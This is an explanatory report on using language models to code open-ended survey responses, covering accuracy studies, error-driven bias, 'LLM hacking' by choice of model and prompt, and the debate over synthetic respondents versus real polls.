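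*Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* (Mellon, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test on survey answers, and its results were very encouraging. It used answers from the British Election Study, which asks people to name the most important issue facing the country. Six language models sorted the answers into 50 categories. The prompt explained some categories but gave only three examples, mainly to show the format. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, matched the original human coder on 93.9% of answers, compared with 94.7% for a second human coder with an hour's training.

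Many people give the same short answer to this question. The 81,266 answers in the test included only 14,923 different ones, so getting the most common ones right was enough for a high score. When each different answer counted once, Claude's accuracy fell to 81.0% and the second coder's to 86.6%. The gap was wider on answers that had not appeared in earlier waves of the survey, where Claude scored 80.9% and the second coder 88.6%. The choice of model also mattered. Meta's Llama 2 reached only 51% on the full set, and the 12 other open models that the researchers tried could not do the task at all.

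A year later, von der Heyde and colleagues obtained much weaker results. They used 5,072 answers from members of a German panel about why they take part in surveys. Two survey researchers had sorted these into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, so the human standard was unusually consistent. With one example per category, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.71, and two smaller open models did much worse. An older machine-learning method had done better on the same data. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 4,048 coded answers was satisfactory, with a macro F1 of 0.87 on the remaining 1,024.

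Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Mellon and colleagues' main figure is accuracy, which depends mostly on the common categories, while macro F1 gives equal weight to rare ones. The topics also differ. Newspapers and websites constantly discuss national problems, so models have been trained on a lot of text about them, and Mellon and colleagues warn that their task may be a best case. People rarely write about why they fill in questionnaires, which was the German study's topic. Language may matter too, but the German study had no English version of the same question, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of topic.

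The coding rules were probably at least as important. GPT-4o did very well on the three most common reasons (payment, interest and fun) but badly on the next two most common categories, "other" and "no reason". The human coders used "no reason" for entries such as "don't know" and "???", but GPT-4o returned no valid code for more than 60% of these entries. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from these two categories. This suggests that the main problem was the codebook's treatment of empty answers rather than GPT-4o's ability to read German. A simple script could catch many empty answers before they reach the model.

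### Tests of newer models

Hudde and Taflinger ran the most informative recent test, using the latest models available in early 2026. The models received the same instructions as the two students, plus one sentence telling them they were expert coders.

| Coder | Kappa against the researchers' codes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 |
| Student assistants | 0.65 and 0.66 |

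OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than the students, while two less advanced models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did considerably worse. None of the three best models did much worse than both students on any code. Adding 200 coded answers to the prompt improved every model except GPT-5 nano, especially on ambiguous answers and on codes where performance had been weak. But these examples gave the models more information than the students had, so the comparison without them is fairer. Coding all 1,419 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1, or $3.30 with the examples.

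This is good evidence that a strong model can apply a detailed codebook as well as a trained student. The answers averaged 15 words and required interpretation, so they were harder to code than answers that name a national problem. However, the study covers only one English question, and the researchers who wrote the codebook also decided which codes counted as correct.

The American polling firm Langer Research reported a less favourable result in *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In the summer of 2025, it tested Claude Opus 4 on 1,166 answers about what was going well in Texas public schools. The firm's analysts had coded the answers using 45 categories. At least one of the model's codes differed from theirs in 71% of answers, and some of the errors were absurd. The model coded "sports" as "food and nourishment", and "access to meals" as both "sports and extracurricular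 activities" and "graduation rates".

The measure was strict, because an answer could have several codes and one extra code counted as a mismatch. The model assigned an average of 1.5 codes to the answers it coded, compared with the analysts' 1.2. But the procedure was probably a bigger problem. Langer Research gave the model a whole spreadsheet through a chat website, with category names as column headings and no descriptions. The model's swapping of sports and meals more likely came from mixing up the 45 columns than from misunderstanding either word.

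Other teams have found that long inputs cause errors. Mellon and colleagues sent 25 answers at a time because some models did worse with more. When Hudde and Taflinger sent 50, they sometimes got only 47 back, so they used batches of 10. If researchers match codes to answers by position, a missing row assigns every later code to the wrong person. They can prevent this by giving each answer an identification number and checking that every number comes back once.

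Most other results from that period fall between these two. At AAPOR's 2025 conference, according to Langer Research's notes, speakers from the consultancy ICF and the polling firm Harris Poll reported that AI coding matched their own in 76% and 75% of cases, respectively. Such figures don't show how well a model will do on a different question, so a researcher planning a new study still needs the hand-coded sample.

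### Errors behind a good overall score

Models are less reliable at coding rare categories, and their accuracy on these categories is hard to check. In the German study, performance tended to fall as categories became less common. A random sample of 200 answers from the AI survey would include about four on AI weapons. If the model correctly identified three of them, its estimated recall would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. Researchers who care about a rare category need to hand-code many more answers, including some that the model assigned to other categories.

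Small groups can disappear in the same way. Yan, Sepulvado and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys*, tested GPT-4o on what 100 members of NORC's AmeriSpeak panel typed when the listed races did not cover them. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 100% across four types of answer. The model's errors included moving "Mayan" from the box for Native American tribes to "other race" and coding "Afghan" as Middle Eastern and North African. If three of the 100 people were Afghan and the model moved all three, overall accuracy would fall by only 3 percentage points, but no Afghans would remain in the category where NORC's staff put them.

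There is less evidence about people who write in a minority dialect or language, because most tests of survey coding have used English answers. The closest result comes from work on interviews by Ashwin and colleagues, cited in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026). A model's coding errors were related to the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education, which is a form of differential error.

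Models also generally perform worse in languages with little digital text. In research cited by *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), which compared GPT models with survey findings on the values of different societies, error rates were more than five times as high for such languages. That research did not test coding, but it is a good reason to check each language separately. If 5% of respondents answer in Spanish, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about ten in Spanish, so the researchers should draw an extra sample of Spanish answers.

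Models can use catch-all categories too often or too rarely. Rothschild and colleagues describe a study by Rogers and Zhang of Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine, in which a model classed more posts as neutral than human reviewers did. Rogers and Zhang suggest that training models to be harmless may be part of the cause. In the German survey, however, the models used "other" too rarely. Researchers can check for both problems by comparing how often the model and the person use each catch-all code in the hand-coded sample.

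Sometimes a model identifies the topic of an answer but not its tone. In the Texas trial, the question asked what was going well, and Claude coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a positive attitude. The AI survey could produce the opposite error because its question assumes that people are worried. A model could easily code "Nothing, I can't wait for it to take my job" under job loss. The codebook should therefore include a category for people with no worries and an example of a sarcastic answer.

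### Letting the model find the themes

Researchers can also skip the codebook and ask the model to create the categories. Langer Research tried this first and found acceptable codes for only 42% of the 500 results it reviewed. The model created 21 categories where the analysts had 45. It put comments about parents under "community involvement", losing a distinction the analysts had made, but created two overlapping categories for praise of teachers. With categories like these, a percentage depends partly on how the model divides the subject. If it split job loss into "unemployment" and "automation at work", neither might reach the top of the list, even if job loss were the most common worry.

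A newer test had better but uneven results. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, had GPT-5.4 and five human coders code 903 answers that European doctoral students gave to six open questions. Both the people and the model created their own codes and grouped them into broader themes. Because the category names differed, the researchers compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two coders agree on whether each pair of answers belongs together. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

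The average score was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. For codes, scores ranged from 0.35 on a question about improving students' finances to 0.85 on a closing question asking for any other comments. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores, so weighting by the number of answers lowers the average for codes to 0.56.

Bergmann and colleagues describe these results as close to the human coders' consistency of 0.68. However, that figure comes from comparing each coder's codes with the same coder's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed. The coders said that the model's categories reflected their own and that they would support using it again, but they gave this opinion after seeing its results.

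A model's themes are therefore most useful as a draft. Researchers can compare them with their own list, decide which distinctions matter for the study, and write a codebook before anyone counts the answers.

### AI coding in a large national survey

Some organisations already use AI suggestions routinely when coding answers. RTI International, an American research institute, codes answers for the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual survey of people who have just received a doctorate in the United States. Its coding standards require two people to code each text independently and a third to settle disagreements. An AI tool called SMART now suggests the most likely codes while the coders work. A staff member still reads each answer and can choose a code that SMART did not suggest.

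RTI reports that SMART cut the manual work on this coding by about 55%, or 303 hours, between 2022 and 2024. That implies the work originally took roughly 550 hours. These are RTI's figures for its own product, and they measure time rather than accuracy.

SMART is also a more limited tool than the models in the tests above. It finds codes close in meaning to the answer and uses records of how people coded similar answers before. This suits surveys with hundreds or thousands of categories, where coders spend much of their time searching the list. RTI International reports that, on one large education survey, training the tool on the project's own categories raised the accuracy of its suggestions from 43% to about 70%. Close to a third of the suggestions were still wrong, so the human decision is essential.

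A tired coder reviewing suggested codes may accept a plausible one without much thought. If both coders see the same suggestion, they may both accept it, which would raise their agreement score without making the codes more accurate. RTI could measure this effect by having one of the two coders work without suggestions on a random sample of answers.

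## What coding errors do to survey results

Readers of a survey see percentages but rarely see how individual answers were coded. A model that codes nearly every answer correctly can still produce a badly wrong percentage if its mistakes in one direction outnumber those in the other.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the AI survey, or 10%, worry most about losing control of AI. Two rates determine what the researchers will report. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of answers belonging in a category that receive its code. Specificity is the share of answers belonging elsewhere that do not receive it. If sensitivity is 0.90, the model finds 90 of the 100. If specificity is 0.95, it also adds 5% of the other 900 answers, or 45 people who worry about something else. The reported share is then 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%. For a true share p, the general formula is

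reported share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The model got 945 of the 1,000 answers right, an accuracy of 94.5%, yet the published figure is more than a third too high. The category is small, so far more answers can enter it by mistake than can drop out of it. With the same two rates, a true job-loss share of 31% would come out as 31.4%, but a 2% share for AI weapons would come out as 6.7%. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of models that infer people's demographic group from their names, argues that the error that matters is the error in the estimate, which accuracy does not measure.

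As with other biases, surveying more people does not remove this one. The 95% confidence interval around 13.5% is 11.4% to 15.6% with 1,000 respondents and 12.4% to 14.6% with 4,000. Neither interval contains the true value.

### Errors that differ between groups

Surveys often compare groups, and coding errors affect comparisons differently from single percentages. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the formula implies that

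reported gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With rates of 0.90 and 0.95, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The researchers may miss a small difference, but they will find a false one only by chance.

Differential error, where error rates differ between groups, can make groups look different when they are not. Suppose that 10% of graduates and 10% of people without degrees worry most about losing control of AI, and that the model correctly identifies 90% of them in both groups. But people without degrees write shorter answers, and the model wrongly puts more of these in the category, so its specificity is 0.97 for graduates and 0.92 for people without degrees. The reported share is then 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 11.7%, for graduates and 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 16.2%, for people without degrees. The researchers would wrongly report that people without degrees are more afraid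 of losing control of AI.

With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this false gap of 4.5 points runs from 0.2 to 8.8, so the gap is only just statistically significant. With 5,000 in each, the interval runs from 3.1 to 5.9, and the gap looks beyond doubt. The usual accuracy check may not catch the problem. Overall accuracy is 94%. A hand-coded sample of 200 would contain about three wrongly added answers from graduates and seven from the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers who plan to compare two groups therefore need a larger hand-coded sample from each.

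Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated how much such errors can distort results. They invented 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 in their statistical model. Three simulated coders then labelled the records.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
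| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three coders gave the result closest to the truth, because the other two coders' mistakes depended on whether the patient had taken the drug, which was the comparison being studied.

Errors can also affect the variable that defines the groups. A common way to infer race combines a person's surname with their neighbourhood. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) confirmed that this method disproportionately classifies members of minorities in wealthier, more educated areas as white, which makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. Language models weakened the link between errors and neighbourhood for some groups, most of all for Black voters, for whom it nearly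 halved across three southern states.

Missing codes can have a similar effect. If a model leaves angry or sarcastic answers uncoded and the researchers drop them, the results underrepresent the kind of respondent who gives such answers.

### When the choice of model changes the finding

Because models make different mistakes, two models with similar accuracy can lead to different conclusions. Yang and Wang tested this on two published studies using eight open models, keeping the data and statistical analysis fixed.

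One study was a trial of a literacy programme in which trained people had scored essays by 5,494 American schoolchildren. The effect size was 0.44 with the human scores. With the models' scores, it was always positive and significant but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the largest effect, so choosing that model would not have solved the problem.

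The other study examined whether Russian state television mentions the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Coding by people indicated that it does, as did coding by some of the models, but two of the eight models produced the opposite result. Two models whose estimates had opposite signs disagreed on half of the news fragments. That much disagreement suggests that the task was unclear, since coders often had to decide whether a report implicitly credited an official. Survey categories with explicit rules should produce less disagreement.

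Other tests have been more encouraging. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, recoded messages from three published experiments. The model's codes differed from those of research assistants no more than the assistants' codes differed from the originals, and the model's codes largely reproduced the original qualitative results. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether articles conveyed a political threat, and its codes produced a trend over time that closely matched the trend from human codes. The same study warns that good coding does not guarantee an unbiased result.

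### "LLM hacking"

A researcher who can choose among models can pick the result they prefer. Suppose someone hopes to show that women worry more than men about job loss. Three models, five prompts and two temperature settings give 30 versions of the codes. If there is no real difference and each version has an independent 5% chance of showing a significant one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The actual chance is lower because all 30 versions code the same answers and their results are correlated, although differential error can raise it again. If the researcher then publishes only a version that shows the difference, readers cannot know about the other 29.

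This can happen without intent to mislead. A researcher will naturally suspect the prompt and rewrite it after a surprising result, but sees no reason to recheck the prompt when the result is expected.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They define "LLM hacking" as any wrong conclusion that results from how researchers set up the model, whether deliberate or not. The study covers 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and open-ended answers from the British Election Study. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o, coded the texts with five to seven prompts per task and produced 13 million labels.

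Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One asked, for example, whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with the model's labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it differed in statistical significance or direction. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate:

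| Error | How often it occurred with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Baumann and colleagues calculated an overall risk by averaging the first rate with the sum of the other two, which gives 31% for GPT-4o. The smallest models reached 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so they don't estimate how many published findings are wrong. Even when GPT-4o's coding led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

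Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false differences in about 70% of cases. Better coding lowered the risk, but in one task some combinations with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

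The study also compared 21 remedies, which differed in how texts were chosen for people to label, how those labels were used, and how a model was selected. Analysing just 100 human labels, without any model labels, reduced false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for approaches that used model labels without correction. Statistical methods that correct model labels with a human sample also cut false positives, but they missed many more real differences. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample lowered the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

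### Objections to the study

In a reply called *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card accepts that different models and prompts can produce widely varying results, but questions how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. They treated human labels as the truth, although a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the students or online workers who did the original coding. About half of the hypotheses did not use the datasets' original information about the texts. Many of these compared texts containing a certain word with texts without it, and the word itself could influence the model's codes. Few researchers would have reason to test such hypotheses.

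Card also objects to using statistical significance as the dividing line. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts an error even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Differences between social groups are almost never exactly zero, so some of the "false positives" may be small real differences that went undetected in the human-labelled data. A random split of the texts is a cleaner test, because any difference between two random halves is due to chance. The study included such splits but, in Card's view, made too little use of them.

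One of the study's results supports this criticism. When Baumann and colleagues analysed 1,000 human labels and no model labels, about 20% of the conclusions still counted as wrong, even though the study defines those labels as error-free. The smaller sample failed to reproduce conclusions from the full data, so whether a difference counts as significant depends partly on how many texts the researchers analyse. The 31% comes instead from running the same tests on the same texts with the model's labels in place of the human ones. Flawless model labels would have reduced it to zero.

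The objections weaken the headline rate more than the finding about manipulation, because a dishonest researcher only needs results to vary and doesn't need the correct answer. Card describes a parallel study by Yang, Xu and colleagues that also found substantial variation, though the estimates from different models generally clustered together, with some extreme outliers. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now old, so repeating the study with current ones would be useful.

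### Model changes in repeated surveys

An annual survey can show a false trend when the AI model that codes its answers is updated, even if no one is searching for a trend. Suppose the true share of people who worry most about losing control stays at 10%. If an update lowers the model's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92, the reported share rises from 13.5% to 16.2%. If the update instead improves specificity to 0.98, the reported share falls to 10.8%, which wrongly suggests that fewer people have this worry than before.

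Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) give an example of how large these shifts can be in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They asked a series of models to identify AI-written texts among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share was 0%. With ten reviews per prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 1% as AI-written, its successor Sonnet 4.6 classed 13%, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 classed 0%. When the researchers sent the reviews one at a time with the same basic instructions, all three models gave 0%. Updating a model can therefore cause errors that depend on a detail of the procedure that had seemed harmless, such as the number of reviews per prompt.

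Models can also err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that some are too lenient and others choose neutral labels too often, so a researcher who switches models mid-project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

Rothschild and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of old answers through the model again. In the earlier example, where the job-loss figure rose from 31% in spring to 36% in autumn, this check can show how much of the rise comes from the model. Suppose the researchers have the autumn model recode 500 of the spring answers, 155 of which (31%) originally received the job-loss code. If it now gives that code to 177 of them, the share has risen to 35.4%. Opinions can't have changed, because the answers are identical, so the new model probably accounts for most of the apparent increase between spring and autumn.

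The researchers should compare the codes answer by answer as well as in total. If 20 answers leave the category and 20 others enter it, the total stays the same, but comparisons between young and old respondents may change. A person can then read the answers whose codes changed and decide which version of the model was right.

If the check finds a shift, the simplest repair is to recode all the spring answers with the new model and recalculate both figures. Using one model for both surveys usually gives a much better estimate of the change, though it does not make either percentage correct. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both surveys, a true rise from 10% to 15% would appear as a rise from 13.5% to about 17.8%, or 4.3 points instead of 5.

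Testing the model on old answers doesn't show how well it codes answers about new subjects. If a chatbot scandal dominates the news over the summer, many autumn answers will mention a subject that was absent from the spring survey. Researchers can check how well the model codes such answers by hand-coding a small sample from each new survey.

### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Researchers can protect themselves and their readers by publishing a dated plan before they start (preregistration). For AI coding, Thomas and colleagues recommend that the plan state the model, the full prompt, settings such as temperature, the number of texts per request, how researchers will handle invalid outputs, and the exact statistical test.

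Preregistration works best when the data do not yet exist. Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers who already have the texts can try dozens of prompts on them and then register the one they prefer. Researchers running a new survey can avoid this problem by publishing their plan before fieldwork begins. But a good codebook depends on real answers. Researchers can develop it on answers from a pilot survey, or set aside a few hundred of the main answers to develop it and fix the codebook, prompt and model before coding the rest.

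For answers that already exist, Thomas and colleagues propose registering the procedure and then using the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. They tested this with 11 setups and 20 models on two tasks with no true effect, the peer reviews and a comparison of food diaries from consecutive days. When a setup produced a false effect with one model, it did not produce one with the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

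In the diary task, about a quarter of all valid combinations crossed the threshold for a false effect. A setup that crossed it with one model was hardly more likely than any other to cross it with the next. The method therefore seems to protect well against lucky results, but less well against mistakes that successive models share. It also commits researchers to a model whose accuracy they have not tested. To limit that risk, they can set a minimum standard in the plan, such as a kappa of 0.7 on the hand-coded sample, and name the next model to try if the new one falls short.

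Researchers can also report their results under several reasonable choices of model and prompt. Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong but different models, and Baumann and colleagues want papers to show the full range of results across models and prompts. For the AI survey, researchers using three models and three prompts might report that the gap between graduates and others was between 2 and 7 points in all nine versions. If the gap instead ranged from −3 to 5 points, readers would know not to rely on it.

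Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can choose which checks to run and publish only the reassuring ones. Card doubts that anyone can define the full set of reasonable choices and notes that running them all could be expensive. Researchers can address much of this by listing a modest number of versions in the preregistered plan and publishing every result. Cost matters less for a survey than for a project with millions of texts. At the price Hudde and Taflinger paid, coding 1,000 answers nine times would cost less than $10. Researchers still need the hand-coded sample, because all nine versions may share the same mistake.

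## What synthetic respondents are and whether their answers count as a survey

Synthetic respondents are simulated people whose survey answers come from a language model. Researchers using them for the AI survey would replace the 1,000 adults with 1,000 prompts and could have results the same afternoon.

### How researchers generate the answers

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, give an unusually full account of the method. They wrote it for Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, but they tried to build the strongest version they could. It has five steps:

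1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the American Community Survey, a large government survey, so that the personas had realistic combinations of age, race, education, income and location.
2. Those records contain no political opinions. The researchers therefore used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source.
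3. They wrote each profile as a background interview, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and told the model to answer 16 survey questions as that person.
4. For each question, the model returned a probability for every answer option.
5. They weighted the personas to match the population and added up the results, as they would for an ordinary survey.

In simpler versions, the model picks a single answer for each persona. Suppose a persona has a 65% probability of supporting compulsory safety tests for AI, 30% of opposing them and 5% of not knowing. A researcher who uses the probabilities counts this persona as 0.65 of a supporter. If the model instead always picks the most likely answer, 1,000 personas like this one will show 100% support rather than 65%.

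The prompt can also supply part of the result. Morris and colleagues told the model that "don't know" should have a probability of 2% to 5% on familiar questions, such as presidential approval, and 18% to 35% on obscure ones. These are sensible guesses, but an ordinary survey measures the share of people without an opinion. In one variant, the researchers also asked the model to estimate the national result directly, then shifted every persona's probabilities until the total was halfway between the two estimates. If the personas averaged 60% support and the direct estimate was 70%, the result would be 65%. The single direct estimate would count for half of the result, however many personas there were.

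### Personas, digital twins and trained models

The personas in most early studies consist of a few demographic facts. They are easy to make, but each fits thousands of people who disagree with one another, so no single person's answers could show that a persona is wrong.

A digital twin is built from data about one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and economic choices. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt. They then asked the person and the twin the same new questions and compared their answers one by one.

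Researchers can also build a twin from an interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. They put the transcripts, which averaged roughly 6,500 words, directly into the prompt. The same people also filled in questionnaires, so the team could simulate each person from demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview, or the interview and survey together. Simulations based on richer information predicted people's attitudes better, but less well than people's own answers from two weeks earlier or later.

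Digital twins require a lot of data from the people they imitate. Participants in that study received $60 each for the interview and the first round of questionnaires and experiments. Even then, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes, no set of inputs fully captures a person. "Digital twin" is also a loose marketing term. The Verasight report's title uses it for personas with census demographics and predicted politics, although nobody had recorded the opinions of the people in those census records.

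Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes work by Kim and Lee, who trained models on surveys repeated over many years. The models could then estimate opinion in years when a survey had left a question out, and on questions respondents had never been asked. Park and colleagues trained an open model on some participants' answers to the target questions and used it to predict other participants' answers. Fine-tuning makes sense for filling gaps in survey data but is less useful for avoiding fieldwork, because someone has to survey people about the subject first.

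### Three uses with different risks

Rothschild and colleagues distinguish three uses of synthetic answers. In the first, researchers use the answers to test a questionnaire and then discard them. For the AI survey, a simulated run might reveal that people who say they have never used a chatbot are still asked about their favourite one. Simulation is less dependable for finding wording that people misunderstand, as the pretests by Adhikari and colleagues showed.

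Researchers can also use a model to fill in missing answers. If about 180 of the 1,000 adults skip the question about their biggest worry, the model could use their other answers to predict what they would have written. But if 90 of them skipped it because they have no particular worry, and the model predicts a worry for all 180, the survey will wrongly report 90 people as worried. Rothschild and colleagues consider the risk greater when the model fills in answers for groups with few or no real respondents, or estimates changes over time.

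The third use is to replace respondents altogether. Rothschild and colleagues avoid the common term "synthetic sample" because nobody has sampled a population. Low response rates are one reason to try it. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025), a study of Chile, presents language models as a possible way to avoid errors caused by incomplete contact lists, refusals and tired respondents. According to an article from Harvard's Ash Center, researchers could also generate data on populations too small to survey well, and ask simulated people follow-up questions immediately.

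In *How a simulation works*, the simulation company Aaru also offers access to small and hard-to-reach groups, such as wealthy households and policymakers. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that synthetic answers are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. This is plausible, because when a group rarely answers surveys, there is less evidence for a model to learn from and less to check its answers against.

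The risk of using synthetic respondents also depends on the decision they inform. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli sees little risk in a party using simulated voters for internal brainstorming, but advises against using them to decide whether to enter an alliance.

### The argument that this is not a survey

Critics of the third use make an argument with three premises:

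1. A survey finds out what people think by asking them.
2. A synthetic respondent's answer is a model's prediction of what a person would say.
3. A prediction of an answer is not an observation of one, even when it is correct.

If all three are true, a set of synthetic answers is not a survey. G. Elliott Morris, who also led the Verasight study, argues this in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), a policy statement for the poll-averaging website FiftyPlusOne. He accepts that simulations are useful for many purposes and may become very accurate, but FiftyPlusOne excludes them because its averages are supposed to combine measurements of what people think.

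AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, defines respondents as human beings and states that digital twins and other AI-generated responses are not research participants. Under the code, words such as "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come primarily from human respondents, and researchers should not use these words for data created through AI.

Few people dispute that synthetic answers are predictions of what people would say, and the companies involved accept this too. Gallup is testing agents based on interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe the agents as predicting how people might respond, and promise that Gallup will never present the results as human responses or use them for its published population estimates.

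The argument depends mainly on the third premise. A forecast of 20 degrees is not a thermometer reading, even if it turns out to be exactly right. Porter makes the same point about campaigns in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), noting that a synthetic answer may be correct even though no voter gave it.

The distinction matters in practice because a person's answer depends on what that person thinks now. Suppose a chatbot scandal in the summer makes many people worry less about their jobs and more about false information. People surveyed afterwards will mention the scandal even if the researchers have never heard of it. Synthetic answers based on spring data will still emphasise jobs. If a developer adds summer news to the prompt, the model might then predict the change correctly, but researchers can confirm that only by asking people. In Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*,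 the forecaster Nate Silver argues that as AI makes statistical inference cheaper, original data become more valuable by comparison.

The argument is about what kind of evidence synthetic answers are, and it does not establish that they are less accurate. Pollsters who survey 1,000 badly chosen people still have to infer what everyone else thinks, and a good model could estimate that more accurately.

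### The reply that surveys already use models

The strongest reply is that respected surveys already involve a great deal of prediction. Aaru pointed to pollsters' modelling choices in defending a simulated health poll, and Marlar and Ritter call simulated responses an evolution of a long tradition of statistical modelling.

Besides demographics, Pew Research Center adjusts its panel surveys for party affiliation and, since June 2025, for the 2024 presidential vote, according to *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote*. The New York Times/Siena poll goes further and now weights on a "synthetic 2024 vote", according to *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. This is the vote respondents remember, checked against official records of who voted and filled in by a model where necessary. The poll also weights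 on a score that predicts each person's 2024 vote from their other characteristics.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, relies on prediction even more. Statisticians fit a model to a survey to estimate opinion in each type of person, and then combine the types according to their numbers in the population:

estimate = (N₁θ₁ + N₂θ₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here N₁ is the number of people of the first type and θ₁ is the share of them predicted to hold the opinion. If 39% of adults under 30 and 29% of older adults worry most about job loss, and adults under 30 make up 20% of the population, the estimate is 0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 29%, or 31%. With thousands of types, many have few or no respondents, so the model also uses data from similar types. The method can correct very unbalanced samples. Si cites a study that estimated voting in the 2012 US presidential election from a sample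 of 350,000 Xbox users.

An MRP estimate for a type with no respondents is a prediction, but it differs from a synthetic answer in where its data come from. The 39% and the 29% in MRP come from people who answered this question in this survey, so if the public changes its mind, new respondents change the estimate. Weighting also relies on respondents' answers and changes only how much each one counts. In a fully synthetic poll, nobody has answered the question, and the percentages come from whatever the model learned elsewhere.

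Morris (2026) has himself built an MRP system that uses a partly synthetic description of the population but takes opinions from surveys, so he does not object to models as such. He and Silver Bulletin also exclude some methods that don't use AI. FiftyPlusOne leaves out predictions from purely statistical models, and Silver Bulletin leaves out MRP "polls", which it considers misleading when their makers imply that they interviewed people in every district.

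The company Aaru tests its simulations against what people do, such as what they buy, and treats surveys as one more check. This is a sound approach for a shop choosing a price, because even real customers' answers about what they would pay are only a guide to what they will pay. It helps less with public opinion, because there is usually no later purchase or vote that would show whether people support, for example, stricter regulation of AI.

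Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, mostly accepts the critics' distinction. He told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulations are tools for different jobs, and that other data would probably not beat asking people how they will vote. On this view, simulation can be useful for forecasting and planning without counting as a survey.

### Hard cases

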